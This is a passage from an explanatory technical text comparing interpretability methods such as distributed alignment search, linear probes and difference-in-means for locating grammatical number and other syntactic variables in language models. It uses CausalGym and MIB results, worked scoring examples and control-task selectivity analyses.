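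In a linear probe, the direction a is the list of weights in a·f(x) + c, which the probe converts into a probability that the subject is plural. Training fits a and the constant c to labels taken from the template. These labels mark which verb is grammatical, regardless of what the model would predict. Scrambling all the model's later layers would therefore not change the direction found by the probe or by the other methods that don't use the model's output.

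Difference-in-means needs no training. It sets a = μ₁ − μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average states of the two classes. LDA also accounts for how much the states vary within each class. It assumes that the two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, and sets a = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). This gives more weight to entries that vary little within a class, since they distinguish the classes more reliably.

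But a direction that separates two classes well can be a poor one for turning one class into the other. Suppose the two averages differ by (1, 1), and within each class the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. LDA's direction is then proportional to (0.25, 4), which is almost entirely the second entry. Swapping one average for the other along this direction changes the state by about (0.07, 1.06). If the later layers read grammatical number from the first entry, the swap barely changes the value they receive. A swap along the difference-in-means direction changes both entries by 1. This may partly explain why LDA does barely better than a random vector in CausalGym, despite its access to the labels.

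The remaining methods don't use labels. PCA takes the direction along which the states vary most. 2-means splits the states into two clusters, chosen to be as compact as possible, and subtracts one centre from the other. If the clusters match the two grammatical classes, 2-means finds the same direction as difference-in-means. This is more likely when the grammatical contrast is the main difference between the states. Subject nouns also differ in meaning, so the largest division among them may not be between singular and plural. The random vector shows how large an effect to expect from an uninformative direction.

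### Settings that change the result

Arora and colleagues train DAS for one pass through the 400 pairs, four at a time, which makes 100 updates. The learning rate (the size of each update) rises to 0.005 over the first tenth of training and then falls back to zero. They repeat this for every layer and every region of the template, because each site gets its own direction.

They chose the settings by testing several on the three smallest models. The scores below are log odds-ratios, which measure how far a swap moves the model's preference from the base's next word towards the source's. A score of zero means the swap had no effect.

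| Method and setting | pythia-14m | pythia-31m | pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, learning rate 0.001 | 1.63 | 3.83 | 5.57 |
| DAS, learning rate 0.005 | 3.91 | 6.04 | 7.55 |
| DAS, learning rate 0.01 | 4.02 | 5.87 | 7.75 |
| Probe, no penalty on weights | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Probe, best L2 penalty | 1.18 | 2.26 | 2.70 |
| PCA, first component | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| PCA, average of first five | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

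Earlier work recommended a learning rate of 0.001. In the smallest model, raising it to 0.005 more than doubled DAS's score, a bigger change than any setting made to the probes' scores.

The main setting for probes is the strength of the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The best strength rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as the width of the state doubled from 128 to 256 to 512. Arora and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger models. They tried two strengths between 10,000 and 10 million on each model and reported the better probe, which gives probes a small advantage over methods with only one setting.

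Probes trained with an L1 penalty, which forces most weights to zero and so makes the probe rely on a few neurons, did worse than probes trained with no penalty. In pythia-70m, they scored 0.75 at best. This fits the idea that grammatical variables are spread over many neurons.

Arora and colleagues leave open why the L2 penalty helps. It may help partly because a strong penalty makes the probe similar to difference-in-means. When the classes are balanced and the penalty is very strong, the probe's weights are nearly proportional to μ₁ − μ₂. Consistent with this, the probe's score in pythia-14m peaks at 1.18 and falls to 1.05 under the strongest penalty, close to the 1.04 for difference-in-means. A moderate penalty would then be a compromise between separating the classes and moving between them.

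DAS settings also don't always carry over from one model to another. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied DAS to filler–gap dependencies in a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. They started with the defaults from Boguraev and colleagues' code, 16 updates on batches of 25 pairs, which left the directions undertrained. Scores levelled off at around 2,000 pairs, so they used 80 updates. Desai and Nair suggest that the defaults suited a larger model with more training data. The number of updates may matter too. Arora and colleagues used the same number of pairs as the defaults, 400, but in batches of four, which gave more than six times as many updates. A model can therefore represent the variable and still get a low DAS score because the search stopped too early.

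### Swapping more than one dimension

Vanilla interchange replaces every dimension of the base with the source's. Multi-dimensional DAS falls between this and swapping a single direction. It learns a subspace with a chosen number of dimensions and replaces the base's coordinates in that subspace with the source's. A variant, Boundless DAS, also learns the size of the subspace. Desai and Nair say it might have found stronger effects than their single direction.

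A larger subspace can capture a variable that a single line misses, but it also has room for other information. Geiger and colleagues found an example in a version of the 2018 language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair, "taxi" in the first sentence becomes "car" in the second. They looked for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, and swapping 256 of the state's 768 dimensions gave the predicted output every time. But when they divided this subspace further, they found that it consisted almost entirely of two parts, one for the identity of each word. What looked like a representation of the relation between the words was only a record of the words themselves. A large subspace at the subject of a sentence could mislead in the same way, by carrying over the noun itself instead of its number.

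Another method keeps the original neurons and learns a mask, which specifies which neurons to copy from the source and which to leave unchanged. A mask is easier to inspect than a direction that combines several neurons, but it can only work if the variable is stored in neurons that encode little else. On the task of matching pairs, a search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60%, while DAS came close to 100%.

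Researchers can also learn a mask over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each state from a few active features out of a much larger set. They train the autoencoder without grammatical labels, hoping that some features will correspond to recognisable properties. If one feature tracks plural subjects, a researcher can copy its value from the source and leave the other features unchanged. How well this works depends on whether the autoencoder learned a suitable feature and how accurately it rebuilds the state.

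### Erasing or reversing a property

All the interventions so far take the new value from a source sentence. A different family of methods needs only the base and a trained classifier. Amnesic probing removes the property and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. With one direction of length 1, the new state is

f(b) − (f(b)·a) a

so the coordinate along a becomes zero. AlterRep instead pushes the state across the classifier's boundary to the side of the opposite value. In the simplest case, with the boundary at zero, this is a reflection, and the formula subtracts twice as much. Applied to the numbers from before, the interventions compare like this:

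| Intervention | New state | Coordinate along a | Coordinate at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Vanilla interchange | (−3, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| One-dimensional interchange | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −1 |
| Erasure | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −1 |
| Reflection | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | −1 |

Removing a single direction is often not enough, because a new probe may still be able to read the property from what is left. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore uses iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on the result, and so on. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the whole series as one matrix,

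P = I − (R₀ + … + Rₙ)

where I leaves a state as it is and each R picks out the part that one of the probes relied on. Every round flattens the states along at least one more direction, which can destroy other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the procedure makes random changes to the states along the way. Two alternatives proved more targeted: mean projection, which removes only the difference-in-means direction, and LEACE, which calculates the smallest change that stops any linear classifier from recovering the property.

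Amnesic probing tests the effect of removing information, while an interchange tests whether the information a probe has identified is sufficient to produce the behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). I think testing sufficiency gives a more precise prediction for agreement.

Erasing a subject's number leaves no correct verb to compare the output with, because grammar doesn't determine which verb follows a subject with no number. A model that defaults to "is" would still be correct for every singular subject, and a drop in accuracy might only mean that the erasure damaged the state. A swap has to turn "is" into "are" and "are" into "is", which is much less likely to happen by accident. Erasure is better for testing whether the model depends on a direction, because a swap can succeed by changing one copy of the number while the model normally relies on another.

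AlterRep can also be used to test a specific prediction. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applies it to sentences that begin like "The skater the officers love", where the next verb is outside the relative clause and should agree with "skater". The intervention changes how the model represents whether the verb's position is inside the relative clause, and the effect is measured by the number of the predicted verb. If the model uses this property as the grammar requires, changing it should shift the prediction towards a plural verb, in agreement with "officers".

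Both methods rely on a classifier, and Khorasani and colleagues object that its boundary may not match how the model uses the property. Their method needs no classifier. It takes the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", before the scores become probabilities, and moves the state in the direction that increases this difference fastest. At the final layer, where they intervene by default, that direction is the model's output weights for "are" minus its output weights for "is". It is the same for every sentence, and the same calculation would work for any two words in the vocabulary. A successful intervention there shows that one can make the model write "are", but not how the model represents the subject's number.

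## Scoring a swap and controlling for methods that can fit anything

A swap changes the model's probabilities for "is" and "are". To compare layers, positions or methods, a researcher has to turn that change into a number. There are several ways to do this, and the same swap can score well on one and poorly on another.

### The log odds-ratio

CausalGym scores a single swap with the log odds-ratio. Write y_b for the base's correct next word and y_s for the source's, with p for the model's ordinary probabilities and p\* for its probabilities after the swap:

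score = ln [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p\*(y_s) / p\*(y_b) ]

Suppose that after the base "The key to the cabinet" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 as the next word and "are" 0.03, and that the swap changes these to 0.05 and 0.20.

1. Before the swap, "is" is 0.30 / 0.03 = 10 times as likely as "are".
2. After the swap, "are" is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 times as likely as "is".
3. The score is ln(10 × 4) = ln 40 = 3.69.

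A score of zero means the odds between the two words stayed the same, and a negative score means they moved further towards the base's word.

The score measures how far the odds moved, not which word ends up more likely. If "is" starts out 1,000 times as likely as "are" and ends up twice as likely, the score is ln(1000 × 0.5) = 6.2. That is much higher than 3.69, but "is" is still more likely than "are".

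The score also leaves out every other word in the vocabulary, so a swap that badly damages the state can still score well. If the swap had left "is" at 0.00005 and "are" at 0.0002, the score would again be 3.69, although the model would now give almost no probability to either verb.

### Counting changed answers

The main alternative is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that a causal model predicts. Geiger and colleagues use it to measure how closely a network matches the causal model. In the examples above, the swap that scored 3.69 counts as a success and the one that scored 6.2 as a failure. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this measure with DAS to study how models choose pronouns.

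Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) compared four hypotheses about how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, decides whether a price lies between two bounds. The baseline, swaps in a randomly rotated space, had an accuracy of about 50% for two of the hypotheses and about 60% for the other two. It depends on how often the causal model predicts a changed answer, because a swap that does nothing is correct whenever the answer should stay the same. The best accuracy for the second pair of hypotheses, around 72%, is therefore only about 12 points above the baseline. In CausalGym, the two sentences in a pair always call for different words, so a swap that does nothing fails whenever the model was right on the base sentence.

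Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, report both a continuous score and a count of strict transfers for "is" and "are". The continuous score is the change in the difference between the two words' logits (the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities), which equals the log odds-ratio. A strict transfer is a swap after which the source's verb has a higher logit than the base's.

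In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues changed a fixed group of 12 sparse-autoencoder features in two ways. The first used feature values from the autoencoder's encoder, and the second refitted those values to the same states. The encoder version produced 175 strict transfers in 304 cases. They then rescaled the refitted version so that it changed the states by the same total length as the encoder version. The logit shifts of the two versions differed by only 0.18 on average, but the refitted version lost 11 of the 175 transfers and gained one elsewhere. A small difference in logit shift can change whether a case counts as a strict transfer when the two verbs are nearly tied.

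Zhang and colleagues rescaled the swap because a method might score higher just by making a bigger change to the state. But there are other ways to make two interventions equally strong. When they instead matched how much each version disturbed the model's whole next-word distribution, the average difference fell to 0.02 and all 304 decisions agreed. This comparison is a bit generous because the distribution includes "is" and "are", so the matching partly equalises the effect being measured. On a small set of reflexives ("himself" and "herself"), matching the length separately at each position gave the closest agreement.

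CausalGym makes no such adjustment. If the direction has length 1, a one-dimensional swap can't move the state further than the distance between the base and the source, but within that limit some methods make larger changes than others.

### One score for a whole model

In a model with 16 layers, a template with six regions gives 96 sites, each with its own average score. Arora and colleagues reduce these to one number by taking the best region in each layer and then averaging over the layers:

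overall score = average over layers of (highest regional score in that layer)

Here is an invented example with three layers and three regions:

| Layer | Subject | Preposition | Last word | Best region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The overall score is (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5. To do well, a method has to find an effective site in every layer. This is reasonable because anything that affects the output must be somewhere in the residual stream at every layer.

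The score of 2 in the middle layer could mean that the method found a poor direction there, or that the model represents the variable across several positions, so that no swap at a single position can transfer all of it. Arora and colleagues found an effect spread over several regions in the middle layers on a polarity task. The overall score can't distinguish between these two explanations or show where the best sites are.

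Boguraev and colleagues instead take the maximum over layers at each position. In the example, this gives 6 for the subject, 2 for the preposition and 7 for the last word. This suits their aim of finding the best layer to intervene on at each position, but a method can score highly because of one good layer even if it fails in all the others.

CausalGym's headline figures are also averages over 29 tasks, whose scores can have very different ranges. With pythia-31m, DAS scores 12.54 on one cleft task and 3.62 on agreement across a prepositional phrase. A 10% improvement on the cleft task would raise the average more than three times as much as a 10% improvement on the agreement task.

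### Control tasks

DAS trains on the model's output, so it might learn to produce the right verb without finding anything that the model uses for agreement. A similar problem had already come up with probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced tasks with random labels, such as a random part of speech for each distinct word. By construction, only the probe itself can learn these labels. If it does almost as well on them as on the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the model.

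Arora and colleagues adapt the idea to interventions, using a set-up from Wu and colleagues. They keep the sentences and the two classes but replace the expected next words with arbitrary ones. In the pronoun task, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". When the base is "John walked because" and the source is "Jane walked because", a successful swap must move the model's prediction from "dog" towards "give". No rule of English connects names to these words, so a high score shows what the method can force the model to do.

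DAS can do this by combining two unrelated parts of the state. Suppose the first entry encodes the name's gender and is 4 higher for "Jane" than for "John". The second entry is the same for both names, but raising it makes "give" more likely and "dog" less likely. Suppose DAS learns the direction a = (0.71, 0.71). With "Jane" as the source and "John" as the base, the source's coordinate along a is higher by 4 × 0.71 = 2.8, so the swap adds about (2, 2) to the base. This raises the second entry by 2, although it was the same in both sentences, and makes "give" more likely. Swapping from "John" into "Jane" subtracts the same amount and makes "dog" more likely.

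This trick relies on the state encoding gender. The control removes the link between the variable and the output but leaves the variable in place. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained language model with a random one and found that probe accuracy on random labels dropped substantially, so that accuracy had depended on the model's states as well as on the probe. Similarly, a high control score for DAS reflects both the flexibility of DAS and what the model's states contain.

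### Reading selectivity

In CausalGym, selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the log odds-ratio on the control task. Arora and colleagues subtract at each site, then take the best region in each layer and average over layers as before.

For DAS, selectivity is usually lower than the original score, as one would expect. With pythia-14m, on agreement across a prepositional phrase, DAS scores 3.47 and has a selectivity of 2.62. But the linear probe scores 3.15 and has a selectivity of 4.66. Its control score must therefore be negative at some sites, which means that the swap moved the model towards the wrong arbitrary word.

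The control measures something different for a probe than for DAS. DAS learns a new direction to produce the arbitrary words. A probe learns only to separate the two classes, which haven't changed, so it should find the same direction as before. Its control score then measures only how the original swap changes the odds between "dog" and "give".

On agreement tasks, "give" is a poor choice of arbitrary word because it is also a plural verb, so it can follow "The authors near the senators" but not "The author near the senators". If the control assigns "give" to singular subjects and "dog" to plural ones, a swap from singular to plural should make "give" more likely when the control's correct answer is "dog". This assignment is a guess, because Arora and colleagues only spell it out for pronouns. It would explain why, on all three subject–verb tasks in pythia-14m, selectivity is higher than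 the original score for the probe, difference-in-means and replacing the whole vector. Some of the probe's apparent selectivity would then come from the choice of control words.

It is tempting to work out the control score by subtracting selectivity from the original score in CausalGym's tables. This doesn't work, because the maximum comes after the subtraction. Take one layer with two regions:

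| Region | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Preposition | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Best value in the layer | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The tables would report 5 for the real task and 3 for selectivity, but these scores come from different regions. Their difference is 2, yet neither region has a control score of 2, and the method's best control score is 4.

### Necessity and sufficiency

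The log odds-ratio has no upper limit, which makes it hard to know whether a score of 4 is good. Yao and colleagues solve this by comparing the effect of a swap with the full difference between the two sentences. They start from the agreement gap G, the average of

ln [ p(base's verb) / p(source's verb) ]

For a model that handles agreement, G is positive on the base and negative on the source. They then intervene in two ways on a component, such as an attention head or a group of neurons, replacing its activity with its average over many sentences or with its activity on the source.

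necessity = (G_base − G_average) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_swap) / (G_base − G_source)

Suppose G is 3 on the base and −3 on the source. If replacing the component's activity with the average lowers G to 1.2, the component's necessity is (3 − 1.2) / 3 = 60%. If swapping in the source's activity lowers G to −1.5, the component's sufficiency is (3 + 1.5) / 6 = 75%.

The numerator of the second fraction, 4.5, is the average log odds-ratio of the swap. Sufficiency therefore expresses CausalGym's score as a share of the effect of changing the subject. At 100%, the swap works as well as typing "keys" instead of "key". Above 100%, it makes the model prefer "are" more strongly than the real plural sentence does. In this example, 50% only brings the average gap to zero, where the model favours neither verb.

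A component can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model keeps two copies of the subject's number, one copy can have low necessity even if swapping it has a large effect. Conversely, a component might be needed to predict a verb at all but carry no information about number. Removing it would shrink the gap, but swapping it would do nothing. Yao and colleagues require both measures to be at least 50% when they identify the neurons in an agreement circuit.

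### Checking what else the swap changed

None of these scores shows whether a swap changed something besides the subject's number. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures this with validation probes, which are classifiers that are not used in the intervention and read the state before and after it.

They measure completeness, which is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how well it preserves other properties. CausalGym uses "selectivity" in a different sense.

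Suppose an intervention on "The boy with the keys" is meant to make the subject plural without changing the number of "keys". For a property with two values, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value, so if the probe gives "plural subject" a probability of 0.95 after the intervention, completeness is 0.95. If a second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that is a drop of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

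Canby and colleagues combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. In this example, reliability is 2 × 0.95 × 0.67 / (0.95 + 0.67) = 0.78. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so its reliability is near 0, while an ordinary average would give it about 0.5.

Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on examples in which the two nouns' numbers are independent, and they train the interventions on separate examples.

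Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT, using the Wikipedia agreement sentences from Linzen and colleagues with the verb blanked out. In the final layer, AlterRep, which pushes the state to the other side of a classifier's boundary, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Iterative nullspace projection, which erases number with the same classifiers, had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because no real sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like an erased state. The comparison therefore calls for caution, since the low completeness may reflect the probes as much as the erasure.

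AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, but nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9. These methods adjust the state by following the gradient of a small neural-network probe until the probe predicts the new grammatical number.

Khorasani and colleagues applied the same protocol to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70m. They compared their own method, which works on the difference between the two verbs' logits, with AlterRep and two of the nonlinear methods. On the Wikipedia agreement sentences, the results for their method, AlterRep and one of the nonlinear methods (FGSM) were:

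| Model and method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, logit difference | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-70m, logit difference | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70m, AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-70m, FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

AlterRep changes the subject's number at least as completely as the new method in both models, so the new method's advantage comes from disturbing the other noun less. On CausalGym's agreement task with a prepositional phrase, the new method's reliability is 0.97 in both models. AlterRep's is 0.91 in Llama but only 0.51 in Pythia-70m, where its completeness is exactly 0.50. A method that pushed every state to the same side would also have a completeness of 0.50, because it would be right for half of the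 sentences. Khorasani and colleagues mention that the probes behind the older methods were only about 70% accurate on some Pythia-70m tasks, which made those methods unstable.

Like other probes, validation probes may read information that the model doesn't use. Canby and colleagues therefore also passed the changed final-layer states to BERT's output layer. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy on the original verbs from 98.6% to nearly zero at most settings, so BERT's preferred verb changed along with the probe's output. Khorasani and colleagues judge their interventions by validation probes alone. Their method is designed to push the final-layer state towards the other verb, so its high completeness adds only that the output of a probe for the subject's number changes too.

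## Which methods score best, on grammar and on other tasks

In CausalGym, the best method depends on whether one subtracts the control score. In the largest model that Arora and colleagues tested, DAS moves the odds between the two words far more than any other method, but after the subtraction it scores lower than both the linear probe and difference-in-means.

### CausalGym's overall scores

This table shows the smallest, the middle and the largest of the nine Pythia models. The score is the log odds-ratio, averaged over layers and all 29 tasks. Selectivity is that score minus the score on the control task. "Whole vector" means vanilla interchange, which copies the source's entire state.

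| Method | 14m score | 14m selectivity | 410m score | 410m selectivity | 6.9b score | 6.9b selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Whole vector | 1.40 | 1.58 | 4.16 | 4.45 | 4.20 | 4.36 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference-in-means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| 2-means | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 2.12 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
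| PCA | 0.48 | 0.54 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has the highest score at every model size. In pythia-6.9b, its score of 9.95 means that a typical swap multiplies the odds in favour of the source's word by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe and about 18 for difference-in-means.

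The methods rank differently on selectivity. DAS and the probe are nearly equal at 70 million parameters (2.87 and 2.86), but the probe scores higher at 160 million (3.27 against 2.93) and in every larger model. Difference-in-means overtakes DAS at 1.4 billion parameters.

The model size at which probing starts to beat DAS depends on the probe. Arora and colleagues report the better of two probes. At 160 million parameters, the other has a selectivity of 2.75, which is lower than that of DAS. Both probes beat DAS from 410 million parameters onwards, so the reversal in the larger models doesn't depend on the choice of probe.

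DAS's selectivity peaks at 3.96 in the model with 410 million parameters and then falls to 2.48 as model size increases, although its score stays around 10. This suggests that DAS can force arbitrary answers more easily in the larger models. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from having access to the model's output during training. In the published abstract, they mention only that DAS outperforms the other methods, which is true of its score but not its selectivity.

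Copying the whole vector (vanilla interchange) has the highest selectivity of any method in models with 160 million parameters or more. This result appears only in the appendix, because the main table omits vanilla interchange. The method involves no training, so it can't adapt to the arbitrary words, but it also doesn't identify which part of the state encodes the variable. High selectivity is therefore not evidence that a method has isolated the variable.

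### Where DAS gets its lead

The size of DAS's lead varies enormously from task to task. Compare agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The guard behind the managers") with one of the polarity tasks, in which "No" at the start of the sentence calls for "any" and "The" calls for "some":

| Task and model | Model's accuracy | DAS | Probe | Difference-in-means | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
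| Agreement, 14m | 77% | 3.47 | 3.15 | 2.85 | 3.28 |
| Agreement, 6.9b | 99% | 4.93 | 4.16 | 3.44 | 4.56 |
| Polarity, 14m | 56% | 5.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Polarity, 6.9b | 96% | 10.46 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 4.03 |

On agreement, DAS is only slightly better than the probe or copying the whole vector. On the polarity task in the small model, its score is eight times that of copying everything. The small model is close to chance on this task, so there is little for the other methods to transfer. But the large model gets 96% right, and DAS still scores more than twice as much as the whole vector. The gap therefore isn't just a result of testing models on grammar they haven't learned. (How one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state is a question for the next section.)

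The same split appears across the whole suite. These are averages of the task scores in the appendix for pythia-6.9b, with reflexives separated from polarity items and clefts from the other filler–gap tasks:

| Group | Tasks | DAS | Probe | Difference-in-means | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 3 | 5.33 | 4.91 | 3.77 | 4.93 |
| Pronoun gender | 1 | 4.18 | 3.58 | 1.37 | 3.81 |
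| Reflexives | 3 | 4.36 | 3.68 | 2.16 | 4.40 |
| Polarity items | 4 | 12.66 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.28 |
| Garden path effects | 6 | 12.54 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 3.37 |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | 11.48 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 3.92 |
| Clefts | 2 | 13.92 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 5.56 |
| Filler–gap | 6 | 9.26 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.63 |

DAS scores within one point of the probe on the first three groups, which all involve number or gender, and leads by 6 to 11 points on the others. Nearly all of its overall lead comes from the 22 tasks in those other groups, so there is little reason to prefer it for studying agreement alone. On agreement across an object relative clause ("The guards that the customers hated"), the probe scores higher, 6.16 to 5.82.

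The probe and difference-in-means score nearly the same on polarity items and most filler–gap tasks, but the probe is clearly better on agreement and reflexives. One likely reason is that subject nouns vary from pair to pair, and a probe can discount some of that variation when it separates singular from plural. In polarity pairs the contrast is always between "No" and "The", so the two classes differ in much the same way every time.

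The contrast between tasks is even sharper for the methods that don't use labels. On the two polarity tasks with "ever", 2-means scores 6.10 and 6.75 in pythia-6.9b, the same as difference-in-means, so its two clusters must match the grammatical classes almost perfectly. On the three subject–verb tasks, 2-means scores about 0.3, while difference-in-means scores between 3.4 and 4.3, so grammatical number is evidently not the largest difference among the states there.

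These scores measure how strong an effect is, not where it occurs. In the two pythia-1b tasks that Arora and colleagues examine more closely, DAS finds larger effects than the probe, but the regions that matter most in each layer are largely the same for both methods. The choice between them may therefore matter less for locating effects than the average scores suggest.

### Where the probe gets its selectivity

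Here are the same groups of tasks in the same model, with selectivity instead of the score:

| Group | DAS | Probe | Difference-in-means | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.94 | 6.65 | 5.05 | 6.68 |
| Pronoun gender | 3.15 | 4.08 | 1.99 | 4.20 |
| Reflexives | 2.67 | 4.30 | 2.50 | 5.06 |
| Polarity items | 1.12 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.66 |
| Garden path effects | 2.46 | 1.50 | 1.03 | 2.37 |
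| Gross syntactic state | 4.15 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 2.26 |
| Clefts | 2.20 | 10.27 | 4.00 | 12.19 |
| Filler–gap | 1.48 | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.80 |

DAS still beats the probe on garden path effects and gross syntactic state. The probe's largest leads are on the six tasks that test polarity items and clefts. Without those tasks, the two methods would nearly tie, with averages of 2.93 for the probe and 2.75 for DAS.

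On polarity items, DAS has a score of 12.66 but a selectivity of only 1.12. It can evidently switch the model between "dog" and "give" almost as easily as between "any" and "some". The probe's selectivity is slightly higher than its score, so the control works here as Arora and colleagues intended.

The cleft results are much less convincing. The probe's selectivity is 10.27, more than twice its score of 4.47, so its control score must be negative. The likely cause is again the control word "give". The cleft tasks contrast "What the young man did was", which calls for a verb such as "make", with "What the young man ate was", which does not. "Give" also fits only the first, so replacing "ate" with "did" should make it more likely. If the control task happens to pair "did" with "dog", that increase counts as a large negative control score.

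Capping each task's selectivity at its original score is a rough correction that stops a method from gaining anything from a negative control score. In pythia-6.9b, the cap lowers the probe's average from 3.79 to 3.05 and the difference-in-means average from 2.85 to 2.44, while DAS stays at 2.48. The probe still leads DAS, but by less than half as much as before, and difference-in-means is about level with DAS. The reversal between DAS and the probe therefore looks real, but the published figures exaggerate it.

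### Tasks with a known algorithm

DAS first succeeded on artificial tasks, where researchers can write down an algorithm in advance and look for its variables in a network. Geiger and colleagues used one such task, hierarchical equality, which involves two pairs of objects. DAS did far better on it than a search through groups of neighbouring neurons, which is good evidence for using directions rather than single neurons. The result doesn't show whether DAS is better than a probe, because a search through neurons isn't a probe.

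Wu, Geiger and colleagues gave Alpaca a price-tagging task to compare hypotheses about the model's algorithm. They used one method for finding directions throughout, so their results don't show how DAS ranks against CausalGym's other methods either.

Artificial tasks have one advantage over CausalGym. In hierarchical equality, swapping the variable for one pair must not change the variable for the other. Most benchmarks for larger models have adopted this requirement, and it changes the ranking of methods considerably.

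### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods for doing this on a common set of tasks. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks, causal variable localisation, closely resembles CausalGym: a method has to find the part of a state that encodes a variable, and interchange interventions test whether it succeeded. (The other track looks for the components and connections that carry out a whole task.)

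The multiple-choice task shows how the scoring works. In one prompt, a box is brown, and the model must pick its colour from four options labelled A to D, with brown last. Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first finds the position of the right answer (fourth) and then looks up its letter (D). In another prompt, called the source, the right answer is second and has the letter X.

1. Swapping the position should make the model choose the second option in the base, so the answer becomes B.
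2. Swapping the letter should carry over the source's answer, so it becomes X.

Copying the whole vector can't produce both results at the same site. To do well on both variables, a method has to separate them.

Two-digit addition tests whether a model has a variable for carrying the one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source's units add up to 7 and nothing carries. MIB also has multiple-choice school science questions, a task about the attributes of cities, and indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

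Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with copying the whole vector and with three kinds of mask, which select neurons, principal components, or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The figures below are interchange intervention accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B (the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer). As in CausalGym, each figure is the accuracy at the best token position in each layer, averaged over the layers.

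| Variable | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on PCA | Mask on SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, position | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Multiple choice, letter | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Science questions, position | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Science questions, letter | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Addition, carry | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| City's continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
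| City's country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| City's language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

DAS comes first in every row, and the mask on neurons is usually second. Sparse autoencoder features do worse than plain neurons throughout, which is disappointing because sparse autoencoders are trained to find more meaningful units than neurons. Mueller and colleagues don't find DAS's success surprising, since it is the only method here that learns its features using the causal model. The masks also use the causal model, but only to choose among existing features.

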